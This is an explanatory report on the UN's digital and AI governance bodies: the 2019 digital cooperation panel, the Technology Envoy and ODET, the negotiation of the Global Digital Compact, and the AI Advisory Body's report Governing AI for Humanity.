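# The UN Technology Envoy, the Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI Advisory Body

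## The 2019 panel's proposals and the Technology Envoy's office

Since 2018 the United Nations has set up a series of bodies and agreements on digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Secretary-General António Guterres first convened a panel of outside experts, which reported in 2019. A Technology Envoy followed in 2021, and his office has since become the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). In 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, and an expert Advisory Body on AI published its proposals. A Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance started work in 2026. All of these work through advice, meetings and agreed texts, and none can pass laws, fine companies or give orders to governments, so their influence depends a good deal on who asked for them and who funds them.

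### Who decides what at the UN

The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat, the UN's civil service. He can convene a panel, publish a report or appoint an adviser on his own authority if there is funding. To create regular posts or spend members' dues, he needs the approval of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The UN General Assembly (2026) reaffirmed its role in the "approval of posts and financial resources" in a draft budget resolution. It exercises this role through its Fifth Committee, which takes advice from the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), a group of budget specialists that reviews the Secretary-General's requests post by post.

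Under the UN Charter, Assembly resolutions are recommendations that do not bind states, while the 15-member Security Council can make binding decisions on peace and security. The main exception is the UN's internal administration. Once the Assembly adopts a budget, members must pay their share and the Secretariat must work within it. The Assembly can therefore create a UN office by resolution, but governments are free to ignore a resolution urging them to protect privacy online.

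Diplomats also distinguish multilateral governance, in which governments decide, from multistakeholder governance, in which governments work things out with companies, engineers, academics and civil society. Internet policy has had both. At the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, companies and campaigners took part but governments adopted the texts. The Tunis text called for an Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where anyone may attend and speak and nobody negotiates a binding outcome. *WSIS Backgrounder* (Teleanu, 2024) traces the summit to a 1998 proposal in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and dates the forum's first meeting to 2006. The Assembly renewed the forum's mandate twice and made it permanent in December 2025.

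People disagree about which arrangement is fairer. A small state has a vote in the Assembly but may struggle to pay for a delegation to a conference full of company lobbyists. Engineers who help run the internet can speak at the IGF but can't vote in the Assembly.

### The 2019 panel

Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. Its 20 members, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, served in a personal capacity. Their report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, was published in June 2019 and made recommendations on access, skills, human rights, security and how countries and others should cooperate. It proposed three alternative designs for this cooperation, which it called architectures.

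- **IGF Plus** would keep the IGF and give it the parts it lacked, such as a "policy incubator" to draft norms that governments and companies could then adopt. An advisory group would set its priorities, and a help desk would answer governments' requests for assistance.
- **Distributed co-governance** would copy the way engineers develop internet standards, with volunteer networks of experts designing norms on one issue at a time. Adopting and enforcing the results would remain a separate matter, mostly for governments.
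- **Digital commons** would treat parts of the digital world as a shared resource, somewhat as international law treats outer space or the deep sea. Separate groups, each under a lead organisation, would write guidance on particular problems and compare results at an annual meeting.

The panel's members did not agree on any one of the three designs, but they did agree on Recommendation 5A. They recommended that the Secretary-General urgently run an open consultation on new mechanisms, with the three designs as a starting point. They also recommended that the UN aim to mark its 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation", a statement of shared values, principles and objectives. As part of this process, they suggested, the Secretary-General might appoint a Technology Envoy.

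The panel worded that last part as a possibility, probably because the idea was already Guterres's. According to ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), he had announced in a 2018 strategy paper, the year before the panel reported, that he intended to appoint an envoy.

For the consultation, UN officials contacted the member states and more than 300 organisations, over 100 of which sent comments. They also held eight round tables on the recommendations. Carvell (2019) found that every respondent to a European consultation welcomed an envoy in the Secretary-General's office. A summary paper on the Internet Governance Forum's site firmly favoured the design that built on the existing forum over the other two. This preference is not very surprising, since many of those who replied regularly attended such forums.

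### What the Roadmap took up

Guterres responded in the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (June 2020). Much of it concerns access to the internet, which only 53.6 per cent of people used, although countries reported that 93 per cent lived within reach of mobile broadband or internet services. He was cautious about institutional reform. He noted "momentum" behind IGF Plus and supported changes to the forum, including a high-level steering body, a shorter agenda, tracks for ministers and members of parliament, and better fundraising. He left the other two designs under discussion, with a possible national or regional pilot of distributed co-governance.

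The UN Secretary-General committed to appointing an Envoy in 2021. He also announced an advisory body on AI, to include member states, UN agencies, companies, academics and civil society, but did not set one up until three years later.

The Global Commitment fell short of what the 2019 panel had hoped for. In their anniversary declaration of September 2020, member states pledged to "improve digital cooperation" and agreed that the UN could provide a platform for the discussion. They did not agree on a fuller statement of principles until the Compact.

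### What the Envoy is for

UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* includes the 2019 panel's list of possible functions for a Technology Envoy. The UN's *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile* announced the first appointment in January 2021. UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes the present mandate.

| | 2019 panel's list | Notice of January 2021 | ODET since January 2025 |
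|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Advise the Secretary-General and spot coming problems | Not mentioned | Advise senior UN officials on technology trends |
| Other UN bodies | Coordinate their digital work | "Complement" their work | Strengthen coordination across the UN system |
| Governments, companies, civil society | Coordinate lightly and promote partnerships | Consult them | Be their focal point and facilitate policy dialogue |
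| Agreed norms | Reinforce them and support compliance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Text to carry out | None | The Roadmap | The Compact |

The most notable change is in the row on norms. Supporting compliance would have been a mild form of inspection, with the envoy asking governments and companies whether they had kept to what they had agreed. Neither later text gives the office that task. Coordination is prominent in 2019, is reduced to "complement" in the notice, and returns in 2025 with the backing of member states. This leaves the envoy as an adviser and go-between who follows up a text he cannot enforce.

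Amandeep Gill, the current Technology Envoy, described the job in similar terms when he took it up. In Swissinfo's *‘If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy’*, he spoke of the UN's "neutral convening role" and of a mix of binding treaties and non-binding recommendations. He hoped regular meetings on the coming Compact would put "soft pressure" on participants to apply it.

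### When two agencies both claim AI

AI is a useful test of the coordination mandate because two agencies could each plausibly claim to lead the UN's work on it. ITU runs a yearly summit called AI for Good. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, drew up the recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted in 2021.

The Envoy could not settle a dispute between ITU and UNESCO. Both are specialised agencies, each with its own founding treaty, budget and governing states. The Secretary-General cannot give their heads orders, and neither can the Envoy, who reports to him. The Envoy could convene the two agencies, map who does what, propose a division of labour, and tell governments which agency to contact. He could also ask the Secretary-General to raise the dispute at the Chief Executives Board, which the Secretary-General chairs and which brings together the heads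 of UN organisations. If neither agency gave way, only their member states could change the mandates or budgets. Those states often send a telecommunications ministry to ITU and an education ministry to UNESCO, so the same government may well back both sides.

UN officials conceded the point about authority in 2024, when they told ACABQ that ODET would practise "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". Since 2020 the two agencies have jointly supplied the secretariat of an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which is open to any interested member of the UN's committee on programmes. The group predates the Envoy's post, so the Envoy's two most likely rivals were already coordinating the UN's work on AI when the Envoy arrived. Member states later refused to give ODET sole charge of the Scientific Panel's secretariat.

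### Three people in eighteen months

On 22 January 2021, Guterres appointed Fabrizio Hochschild as Technology Envoy. Hochschild, a Chilean who had worked for the UN since 1988, had overseen the follow-up to the 2019 panel. Days later, Guterres placed him on leave while investigators looked into three women's complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, Reuters reported. He denied any wrongdoing, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy*. Guterres dismissed him after a yearlong investigation. The UN kept the findings confidential and its spokesman gave no reasons for the dismissal, according to Lederer's *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*.

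Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general in the UN's economic and social department, ran the office in the meantime. Guterres appointed Gill in June 2022, and Gill started on 18 July. He is a former Indian diplomat who had been executive director of the 2019 panel's secretariat, which had helped to describe the post.

The first appointment also annoyed some governments for reasons unrelated to the complaints. The Association for Progressive Communications, a coalition of civil society groups, had written to Guterres in October 2020 asking him to choose transparently and appoint someone with technical expertise. A Western diplomat told PassBlue that the UN would normally have invited states to propose names. Guterres did not have to do so because the post was the Secretary-General's own.

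### From donors' money to the regular budget

The office relied on donations until the end of 2024. ACABQ put the total at $5.27 million from January 2021 to November 2024, although the donations listed in its table add up to only about $5 million. The European Union gave $1.8 million and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave $1.5 million. On 30 November 2024 the office had eleven positions, two of them vacant. Three of the nine staff were junior professional officers, trainees whose home governments usually pay for them.

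The Compact asked the Secretary-General, in paragraph 72, to propose a permanent office. He requested $2.69 million for 2025 and $3.44 million for 2026 to pay for sixteen regular posts. Six would replace donor-funded positions, including Gill's, and ten would be new. Twelve would be in New York and four in Geneva, where many of the agencies that ODET is supposed to coordinate have their headquarters.

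ACABQ accepted the six conversions but advised against all ten new posts. It wanted a clearer account of the coordinating role first, and a reassessment in the next budget. It also recommended cutting the travel and consultant budgets by a tenth and removing $7,600 for utilities and maintenance in Geneva, because the UN's office there could absorb the costs of the one remaining post. The Fifth Committee followed this guidance, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The UN General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 24 December 2024 in resolution 79/258, *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024). ODET opened on 1 January 2025.

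Funding was also tight for the whole Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is annexed. Guterres had asked for $8.5 million, but IISD, an institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that the Assembly granted $2.9 million.

With the Assembly's backing, the office's six core salaries now come from the dues of all member states, so its head no longer has to raise his own pay. Guterres could have closed his Envoy's office at any time, but a successor who wanted to abolish ODET would have to go back to the member states. Those states also now examine its posts and structure when they review the budget. ODET kept the Envoy's office's advice, outside contacts and policy dialogue. Its new mandate added system-wide coordination and follow-up to the Compact, but no authority over other agencies.

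### Centralisation and duplication

The most persistent complaint is that the office pulls work towards New York. *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024) described "turf battles" with ITU and UNESCO, whose supporters suspected Gill of wanting authority over the two agencies. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Lynch that Gill wanted to "seize control of the process" and centralise governance in the UN, which Komaitis thought likely to end in disaster for systems as complex as the internet and AI. The United States objected to new bureaucracy for tasks that agencies already performed.

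ODET has six regular posts and no power to instruct anyone, so the charge of a takeover is hard to defend if taken literally. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, made a subtler version of it to Lynch. He worried that technical decisions become more political as more business moves to UN headquarters, where states dominate, though he did not think Gill wanted to break the technical cooperation that holds the internet together. Even an office with very few staff can make technical decisions more political in this way. The decision on posts did not ease this concern, since it placed five of the regular posts in New York and one in Geneva. Some delegations had also asked for a presence in the global South, and ACABQ suggested placing staff in the UN's regional commissions.

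The critics have a stronger case on duplication. ACABQ listed five coordination groups that predate ODET. The oldest dates from 1946 and the newest is the working group on AI. UN officials replied that none had a mandate across all sectors to coordinate work on the Compact and deal with outsiders about it. They presented ODET as a small office and an "honest broker", useful above all to small delegations that need one place to start. They also said that a 2021 survey, which covered more than 40 UN entities and drew over 500 submissions, had helped the office avoid overlap. UN ODET likewise writes of working with other entities to ensure "synergy and non-duplication". ACABQ heard these answers and still asked for a comprehensive map of who coordinates what.

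A minister visiting New York on 21 September 2026 would have had invitations to two UN events on the same broad subject. ODET held its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* at a venue on Third Avenue from 9 am to 4:30 pm, followed by a reception. That evening, ITU and the UN Development Programme held the fourth edition of their digital event at UN headquarters. *Digital@UNGA 2026* (Roberts, Zakhozhyi and Lao, 2026) describes that event as a call to shape the digital future "together". The two programmes may still have complemented each other well.

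### Budget cuts and a new Secretary-General

In its proposed budget for 2026, the UN sought additional resources for ODET. The Assembly later approved a budget of $3.45 billion, which largely followed Guterres's proposal to cut funding by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. These figures cover the whole Secretariat and do not show how ODET fared, but they make it unlikely that all ten of the refused posts will be restored soon, and losing even one post would matter in an office this small.

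Gill still heads ODET, but a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and can appoint someone new to senior posts like his. Member states are also due to review the Compact in 2027, and following up the Compact is a large part of ODET's work. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that a procedural decision on the scope of that review could largely determine the UN's role in technology, and that this decision may be made before the new Secretary-General arrives.

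## The Global Digital Compact: what states agreed and how the text changed

The Global Digital Compact is a political commitment that UN member states made on 22 September 2024. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration on peace, development and UN reform that the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/1. States do not ratify the Compact as they would a treaty, so it is not legally binding. It has no court, inspectors or fines to enforce it, and a government that breaks a promise risks little more than embarrassment at a review meeting.

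The Compact also differs from the "Global Commitment" that the 2019 panel proposed, which governments would have made together with companies and civil society. Governments alone negotiated and adopted the Compact, though other organisations may endorse it.

### From "Our Common Agenda" to a first draft

According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, Guterres proposed the Compact in his 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, *Our Common Agenda*, which built on member states' 2020 anniversary pledge.

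The UN opened a public consultation in 2023. Researchers on the internet's domain name system analysed the written submissions, and DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) lists the recurring requests. Respondents wanted internet governance to stay multistakeholder. Before any draft of the Compact existed, they were already asking the UN to keep using WSIS and the IGF and not to create duplicate processes, especially ones run by governments.

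Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations in 2024. As "co-facilitators", their UN ambassadors chaired the talks and wrote each draft, starting with the "zero draft" in April. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names and internet addresses, was pleased with parts of the zero draft. The co-facilitators had left out a Digital Cooperation Forum, a yearly meeting that Guterres had suggested in 2023. They had also recognised engineers as a separate stakeholder group and expressed support for the IGF.

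### The five objectives and the AI clauses

In the adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states set themselves five objectives.

1. **Digital divides:** connect the remaining 2.6 billion people to the internet, along with all schools and hospitals, and teach digital skills.
2. **Digital economy:** help small firms and developing countries take part, including through technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".
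3. **Digital space:** protect human rights online, keep the internet open and global, and counter abuse and disinformation.
4. **Data governance:** protect privacy while making it easier to share data and move it across borders.
5. **Artificial intelligence:** "enhance international governance" of AI for the benefit of humanity.

All of this applies only "in the non-military domain", so military uses of AI fall outside the Compact.

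Only a few of the clauses on AI have practical consequences. In paragraph 56, states committed to create two bodies within the UN, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Panel is to assess the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI by drawing on existing research, and is to have balanced geographic representation. The Dialogue is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and is to take place alongside existing UN conferences. In paragraph 57, states left nearly everything else about the two bodies to later talks. They asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two new co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out the terms with governments and consult others. The Assembly approved those terms in August 2025.

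Paragraph 63 concerns money for AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the training, data and computing power they need to use AI. States asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and to take into account the Advisory Body's idea of a global fund, but no state promised any money. Paragraph 72 contains the request that led to ODET.

Paragraph 74 provides for a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General is to supply a progress report. The Assembly's President should appoint two more co-facilitators during the 81st session to settle how the review will work.

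These requests have an advantage over most of the Compact because each gives a named official a task and a session in which to do it. Most of the other commitments are promises by all states together to act by 2030, with nobody in particular responsible.

### How the wording changed

The table compares four versions of the compact: the zero draft, which Teleanu annotated in *Global Digital Compact*; revision 2, dated 26 June (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024); revision 3, dated 11 July (United Nations, *GDC Rev 3*, 2024); and the text states adopted in September.

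| | Zero draft | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet governance and WSIS | Uphold the IGF; adapt WSIS work to the Compact | Follow the Tunis Agenda; IGF has a "central role" | No mention of Tunis in this clause; IGF is the "primary" multistakeholder platform | Follow Geneva and Tunis, including on "enhanced cooperation"; IGF still "primary" |
| Internet shutdowns | Refrain; any restrictions must pass a legality test | Same, extended to other measures against internet access | Same as revision 2 | Refrain, with no test |
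| Scope of objective 5 | Emerging technologies, including AI | AI and emerging technologies | AI | AI |
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, plus early warnings | Annual reports | No timetable | No timetable |
| Dialogue on AI | Annual, among experts | Annual, among member states | Governments and all stakeholders; no timetable | Same as revision 3 |
| Money for AI | Global fund with a $100 million target | Global fund, no amount | Invitation to develop options | Request for voluntary options |

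The drafts went back and forth on internet governance. The zero draft suggested that WSIS adapt its "action lines", the headings under which UN agencies carry out the summit's goals, to reflect the Compact. That would have put the newer agreement above the older one. In revision 2, the co-facilitators cited the Tunis Agenda and the principles of NETmundial, a multistakeholder meeting held in Brazil in 2014. Revision 3 dropped both references from the governance clause. The Tunis text eventually returned, but with a phrase that worried internet organisations.

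The phrase "enhanced cooperation" dates from the Tunis summit. Some governments take it to mean that states should have their own body for internet policy, while others think it describes ordinary cooperation among everyone involved. DNSRF warned that its return could reopen the way to new intergovernmental bodies. The risk looks modest, since the phrase appears once and states also agreed that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". The matching sentence in revision 3 had only "global in nature", followed by a list of the groups involved.

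Up to revision 3, the clause on internet shutdowns included a test from human rights law, under which any restriction on internet access had to be lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Revision 4, which leaked in late August, replaced the test with a weaker requirement that restrictions should accord with "national legislation, compliant with international law". DNSRF called this a major missed opportunity. By September, states had dropped that wording too and simply agreed to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access".

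This wording is better than revision 4 because it does not let a government use its own legislation as the standard. It is harder to say whether it is better than revision 3. An unqualified promise sounds stronger, but governments do restrict access, and revision 3 would have given campaigners a checklist to hold them to when they did.

The direction of change is clearer on AI, where states kept the two institutions but removed most of the detail about them. The original dialogue would have brought together outside experts and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems. Later versions made it a meeting of governments, then of governments and other stakeholders. The description of the UN's role in AI governance also weakened, from "central" in the zero draft to "critical" in revision 2 and "important" in revision 3. Removing "emerging technologies" from objective 5 narrowed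 the Compact's governance work to AI, although the phrase remains elsewhere in the text and in ODET's name.

States also replaced some numerical targets with general wording. The zero draft, from April, contained goals of basic digital skills for 80 per cent of people and broadband prices below 2 per cent of average income among the poorest 40 per cent. The adopted text replaced these figures with "as many as possible" and "accessible to the widest section of the population", respectively. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) described the objectives as "quantifiable and measurable". This is true of a few of them, such as a 50 per cent increase in data for monitoring the UN's development goals, but the description fits the April draft much better.

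### The silence procedure in July

On 12 July 2024 Sweden and Zambia sent revision 3 to member states under a silence procedure, with a deadline of 3 pm New York time on 16 July. If no state had objected by then, the text would have counted as agreed. An objection, known as breaking silence, reopens only the passages at issue, so a state can keep bargaining over a few paragraphs without rejecting the rest.

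Many governments broke it. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, named the European Union, the Group of 77 and China, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor of internet policy, counted more than ten states and added Russia to the list in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024). He dated the objections to 17 July, a day after the deadline ICANN gave.

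These governments wanted different things. According to Kleinwächter, Western critics disliked the proposals for new institutions and processes on data, AI and follow-up, and wanted more support for the IGF. Surasky described a clash between the United States and China over technology, a European Union that was more willing to accept restrictions, and developing countries that wanted to treat AI as a global good. He also reported disagreements within the Group of 77 and China. The disputed paragraphs covered internet governance, AI and follow-up, which helps to explain why the wording on these subjects changed so much.

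The negotiations also became less open. The UN had published the earlier drafts, but revision 3 reached the public through a leak. On 22 August the Envoy's office held its first consultation with outsiders since May, where each speaker had two minutes. DNSRF wrote that because only member states took part in the negotiations, the wider internet community had been "entirely blind" to where governments disagreed.

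### Adoption on 22 September

The last challenge came at the Summit of the Future in New York, where states were to adopt the Pact and its annexes. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reported that Guterres had three speeches ready because the outcome was uncertain, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case things were unclear.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed an amendment stating that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, a principle already in the UN Charter. Its backers included Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. Vershinin also complained that the co-facilitators had put forward a text that states had not first agreed by consensus.

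The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved to take no action on the amendment. The motion passed 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) gives these figures as a vote on the amendment, but the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's country list has Russia and its partners voting against, which only makes sense if the vote was on the motion. The Assembly never voted on the amendment. It then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

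Not every government was content, although both documents were adopted without a vote. Vershinin announced afterwards that Russia was "distancing itself from the consensus" on them, TASS reported. China had abstained on the motion but welcomed the Compact, and its foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted digital governance "with the UN as the main channel". Many internet organisations feared governance of roughly this kind.

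### Duplication and closed doors

While revision 3 was under silence, the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, argued in detail that the proposed follow-up would duplicate existing work. Its *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) asked states to delete paragraphs 72 to 76, which provided for the new office, the implementation map and the review. The Society argued that existing bodies could do the follow-up, including the IGF and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN body of governments that tracks progress on WSIS. It said that more meetings would cost more, and that small countries and organisations would struggle to attend them all. It also said that letting governments alone decide how the review would work contradicted the Compact's multistakeholder principle.

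ICANN was less critical of the same draft and called its internet section an improvement on earlier versions. The co-facilitators had also proposed no new body for internet governance and had left the IGF as the main forum for discussing it.

The adopted text partly supports each position. States promised to build on the IGF and the WSIS Forum, a yearly meeting on the summit's goals, and to include the implementation map in an existing report on WSIS. But they kept the office and the separate review, so officials now have to follow up on two sets of digital commitments that overlap substantially.

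Member states dealt with the overlap in December 2025, when they completed the twenty-year review of WSIS (WSIS+20). They made the IGF permanent, so the fear that the Compact would push it aside has not come true so far. They also asked the UN's inter-agency group on the information society for a joint road map covering WSIS and the Compact. The request, as quoted by ITU, calls for a "unified, resource-efficient approach" that "avoids duplication", which suggests that governments did not think the two processes already fitted together.

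The record of 2024 gives more support to the complaint that outsiders were shut out. They lost access just as states were bargaining over the paragraphs that concerned outsiders most. WSIS+20 was more open. Its co-facilitators set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, and CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* reports that a coalition of technical organisations praised the process as inclusive and transparent. The talks were still difficult, which suggests that governments find it hard to agree whether or not outsiders take part. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, recounted that states contested a compromise draft days before the deadline and that the Assembly's President had to step in.

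### The language on human rights

Human rights groups worried that the text was losing some of its protections with each round of bargaining. In April, Global Partners Digital's *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) found too few human rights conditions in the passages on digital public infrastructure, such as national identity and payment systems. Civil society groups repeated their concerns in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), three days after states broke the silence procedure in July. Konstantinos Komaitis, whom Surasky quotes, called revision 3's human rights section "a gift to any country that seeks to evade its human rights obligations".

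Several specific losses support the criticism:

- **Surveillance and encryption:** in the zero draft, laws in these areas had to respect privacy, freedom of expression and due process. The adopted standard is compliance with "international law", without naming any right.
- **Advice:** the zero draft contained a request for a proposal on a UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service. In the final text, states merely "acknowledge" the UN human rights office's efforts to offer such advice with voluntary funding.
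- **Armed conflict:** revision 2 contained a reference to international humanitarian law, the law of war, which disappeared when the Compact became non-military.

There were gains as well, most of them in revision 2. States added human rights to the title of objective 3. They committed to "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms" against abuses, and to refrain from restricting the flow of information in ways that break their legal obligations. All of this survived to the end, so Komaitis's description seems too harsh. Secrecy may explain what happened to the shutdown clause, but not the losses on surveillance and the advisory service, which also date from revision 2, before the talks closed to outsiders. A simpler explanation is that many governments dislike specific limits on what they may do, and negotiators who need consensus have to accommodate those governments.

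In the WSIS+20 outcome, states reaffirmed a digital future "grounded in human rights and the principles of the UN Charter", according to Global Issues' *At nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards* (2025). This wording restates the principle but is too general to replace a specific test like the one on shutdowns, which states dropped.

### What states and officials have carried out

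By December 2026 the UN had set up the office and both AI bodies, for which the Compact gave its clearest instructions. Progress elsewhere is harder to measure, partly because states removed the tools for measuring it. The zero draft provided for a public portal, annual progress reports and a review every two years. The adopted text has only one scheduled review and the implementation map, a survey of what UN bodies and others are doing. Revision 3 still called for the map to identify possible "time-bound targets", but the adopted text does not, so the map can record activity without showing whether anyone is behind.

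UN agencies have done some of this mapping through WSIS. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, for example, follows the Compact's AI section paragraph by paragraph. States requested a joint road map at WSIS+20, which the agencies had to prepare within existing budgets. It was due to be presented to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2026.

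The Compact asked Guterres to open it for endorsement by companies, universities and other organisations from December 2024 and to publish the results. Endorsement is a weak measure of progress because endorsers take on no duty to report. Readers could take a long list of names as a sign of goodwill, but would learn little from it about what anyone had changed.

The data governance working group may matter more. Under revision 2, the General Assembly would have started deliberations towards international arrangements on data, possibly including common standards and liability rules. States instead gave the subject to the Commission, which formed a working group in 2025 to discuss principles, compatibility between national systems and data flows across borders. The Compact encourages the group to report to the General Assembly no later than the Assembly's 81st session. That session runs from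 September 2026 to September 2027, when the session in which states are to review the whole Compact begins.

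## The AI Advisory Body and its report, Governing AI for Humanity

Guterres announced an advisory body on AI in the 2020 Roadmap and set it up in October 2023 as the High-level Advisory Body on AI. It had 39 members, including the Technology Envoy, and could only give advice. Guterres chose the members, donors paid for the work, and the Envoy's office supplied a small secretariat. Governments could nominate candidates but did not vote on the membership or approve the findings. By contrast, the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel on AI, so member states set its terms and can change them.

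### Who the members were and how they worked

The members came from 33 countries, and Guterres picked them from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Other members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; Mira Murati, then of OpenAI; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety research. Another member, Vilas Dhar, runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of the main donors to the Envoy's office.

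All the advisory body's members served in a personal capacity, but some worked for the companies concerned, so it is reasonable to ask how independent their advice on governing AI could be. The company members evidently had no veto, since *Governing AI for Humanity* sharply criticizes the concentration of power in a few firms and says that AI cannot be left to "the whims of markets alone".

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Between the two reports, the members held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. Both reports represent a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who supported which recommendation.

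The Envoy's office surveyed 348 people from 68 countries for the Advisory Body in May 2024. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse in the next 18 months. The figure was 78 per cent for damage to the integrity of information, 75 per cent for states' use of AI in armed conflict and 74 per cent for inequality arising from control of the technology. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting in unintended ways, including escaping human control.

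The office invited its own and the members' contacts, then people those contacts suggested, so the respondents were not a random sample of experts. Only 127 of the 348 reported technical experience of building AI. Because the question about loss of control covered a short time frame, a respondent who expected serious trouble in five years could honestly have answered "not concerned".

The Advisory Body took the differences between regions as evidence that a narrow group of countries would overlook other people's concerns. The survey only modestly supports this conclusion. On 11 of the 14 harms, the average scores of Western and other respondents differed by 0.2 or less on a five-point scale. Men and women differed more than the regions did on ten of them.

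### The argument for a UN role

*Governing AI for Humanity* argues that AI's effects cross borders, but that existing initiatives leave most countries out and nobody coordinates them. It argues that only the UN has a wide enough membership to fix these problems.

Companies gather AI training data from around the world and sell access to the same model in many countries, while a national regulator's powers stop at the border. Few people dispute that AI crosses borders, but that doesn't mean the UN needs new institutions to govern it. In its comments on the interim report, the US government argued that AI's risks depend on how people use it, so the agencies that know each field should deal with them. The UN's food agency could look at AI in farming, for example, and its weather agency at AI in forecasting.

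The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, responds that each agency has a narrow mandate and deals with a similarly narrow ministry in each country, which leaves nobody responsible for the whole. It also concedes that global governance of every aspect of AI would be "impossible and undesirable". Its remaining claim, that governments need somewhere to compare their approaches, is fairly modest. The United States did not really object to that, but thought existing meetings such as the IGF could serve that purpose.

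To show that most countries are left out, the Advisory Body checked which states had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of them. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African states and none of the 29 states in the Western group.

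The members also reported that seven countries had joined all seven initiatives. This means less than it seems to, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and only G7 members could have joined all seven. The count also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which all have a far wider reach. The figure of 118 is still a fair measure of how many countries were missing from these particular talks.

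A more serious objection is that the missing countries may not matter much for the most dangerous systems, because only a handful of states host the companies that build them. An agreement between the United States and China would probably do more for the safety of advanced AI than 118 more signatures on a declaration. The members answered that limits on AI work only if every country accepts them, since governments might otherwise compete by offering looser rules. They admitted in a footnote that any given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced ones get more expensive. Falling prices are a good reason to include everyone, but the rising cost of the most advanced systems favors starting with the few countries that can pay for them. Small groups don't always stay in agreement, though. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement six months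 later.

The evidence on coordination is mixed. The number of AI standards from the main international standards bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, and those bodies have not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". Businesses told the members that inconsistent standards raised their costs. Inside the UN system, the members listed 29 documents specifically on AI, none of them binding. A large number of documents does not prove that the lack of a coordinator has harmed anyone. The US government wanted agreement on where the existing agencies fell short before anything new was created, and it wanted standards to stay with the organisations that already write them.

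The members described the UN as "far from perfect" but valued its legitimacy, its basis in international law and its predictable procedures, which let governments that distrust each other keep talking. Universal membership makes strong agreements difficult, because 193 governments tend to agree on weak texts, as the drafting of the Compact showed. Companies make most of the important decisions about AI but have no vote. The members acknowledged this "mismatch" and proposed giving companies and civil society a part in each UN meeting on AI. That would let governments question the companies, but it would not oblige the companies to change anything.

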